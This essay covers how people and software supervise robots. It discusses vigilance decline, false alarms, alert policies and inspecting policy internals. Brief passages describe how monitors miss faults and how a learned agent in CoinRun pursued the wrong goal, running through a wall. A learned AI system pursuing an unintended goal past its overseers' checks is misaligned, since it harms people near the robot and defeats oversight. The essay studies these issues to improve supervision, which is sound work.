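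A robot's success rate can hide changes in its movements that matter to people nearby. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that altered inputs can substantially change the movements of vision-language-action models even when the models still complete the task. A tester who records only whether the task was completed would miss, for example, an arm that now swings closer to someone's face.

Varied testing works well when a tester can think of another explanation for the robot's behaviour and stage a situation that would expose it. If a robot stops for workers in high-visibility vests, it may be responding to the vests rather than the people, and she can check by sending a dummy without a vest across its path. But she may not think of the vest if everyone in the warehouse wears one.

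### Missing a visible fault

Even when a fault is easy to see, the observer has to notice it in time. People do this well when they expect a fault. In *My Caregiver the Cobot*, participants watched a robot arm that failed 5 to 15 seconds into every trial, and clicked when they noticed the failure. They recognised 82 to 90% of the failures on average, depending on how a display showed them what the robot perceived. They failed to click in only five trials. Trials also counted as unsuccessful if someone clicked too early or suspiciously fast, so the percentages understate how many failures people saw.

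People can also react quickly. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) studied five people's facial reactions to a robot's errors. On average, their expressions changed 0.02 seconds before the error visibly began, although the standard deviation was 2.2 seconds. But an expression doesn't stop a robot. In *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, eight people took about 0.75 seconds on average to respond to wrong movements by an orthosis, a motorised brace. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 37 cm in that time.

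A supervisor may wait hours for a fault. During such a watch, people miss more signals as time passes, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The paper *The vigilance decrement* traces research on it back to 1948, and at least one early study found that people also respond more slowly. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* summarises earlier research as showing that the decline typically occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

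*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* explains that people monitoring displays miss rare targets more often than frequent ones and respond to them more slowly. Improving a robot can therefore make its remaining faults harder to catch, because they become rarer.

Researchers disagree about how much of the decline is a loss of perception. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that a falling detection rate can mean that people distinguish signals less well, or that they have become more reluctant to report one. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. It measures sensitivity as

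d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a supervisor at first catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 10% of normal moments, which gives a d′ of 2.56. An hour later she catches 75%. If her false alarms have fallen to 3%, d′ is still about 2.56 and she has only become more cautious. If they have stayed at 10%, d′ has dropped to 1.96 and she is seeing less. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites researchers who attribute much of the decrement to caution. If they are right, changing a supervisor's incentives might help as much as giving her a break. Until somebody does so, she still lets more faults pass.

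Watching several robots divides her attention further. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023) limits each operator to five camera views, based on an earlier experiment by the same group. Suppose she looks at each of five robots in turn for four seconds. A two-second fault has only a 30% chance of being visible while she is looking at the faulty robot. If the fault persists, she first sees it after 6.4 seconds on average, even if she recognises it at once.

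Intervening can also do harm. In *Should we get involved?*, operators' interventions in teams of robots significantly increased the number of failed tasks, because the operators took robots away from their assigned tasks to do something else. A supervisor who watches only the robot she has taken over may not notice the effect on the others.

### Alarms and requests for help

Software doesn't get bored, so it could watch the robots and alert a person when something goes wrong. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tests this with 20 people who supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts based on a threshold, and one with alerts timed by a learned policy. The robot's difficulties included narrow passages, deadlocks and moving back and forth without progress. Vigilance usually takes longer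 than ten minutes to decline, so the study is better suited to testing whether alerts help busy supervisors than bored ones.

False alarms are a problem when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in one run in a thousand, and a detector catches 95% of failures but also raises an alarm in 5% of good runs. In 10,000 runs, the detector will catch nine or ten failures and raise about 500 false alarms, so about one alarm in 54 is real. A supervisor who has checked fifty false alarms may dismiss the next alarm.

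An alarm also detects only what its designers have defined as failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure as not completing the task, and the detector's job as flagging such a run as early as possible. This definition covers a robot that gets stuck, but not one that moves dangerously while completing its task.

Requests for help have the same weakness if the robot makes them only when it is uncertain. The left-reaching arm may be just as certain when the cup is on the right, in which case it won't ask for help.

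### What inspection would change

Inspecting the decision process helps most when the same behaviour could have several causes. In a decision tree, a reader could spot the left-reaching arm's fault. Neural networks offer less direct evidence. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) cites studies that found internal features associated with memorised movements. Chen and colleagues examined 45 simulated runs in which π0.5 performed a familiar task instead of the one it was instructed to do. They compared its internal state with the states that ten possible instructions would produce. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the instruction for the task it had performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 runs.

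They also tested whether this state affects the robot's actions by replacing it, in 200 runs, with one from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of those runs, compared with none of 200 control runs. It never completed the other task, so the state influences where the arm goes, but replacing it wasn't enough to produce the whole behaviour.

Reading the wrong part of a network can mislead. In CoinRun, the critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions next to the wall at the end of a level. This suggests that the program's goal was to reach the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the program ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, although anyone who had read only the critic would have expected it to stop.

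Inspection is less useful when the trainer's view is incomplete. It might reveal that the fingers aren't touching the object during an apparent grasp, but only if they have contact sensors. Lang and colleagues suggest letting people query the policy for facts they can't see, and note that getting a network to report the information it holds is still an unsolved problem.

Inspection doesn't solve inattention either, because a supervisor can neglect a readout as easily as she can neglect a robot. Software could monitor the readout for her and stop the arm when its internal state matches a task other than the one she asked for. Written reasoning would be less suitable for this, since the text can differ from what the arm does. Chen and colleagues' 45 runs were all failures of one kind, so they don't show how often such software would stop a robot that was doing the right thing.
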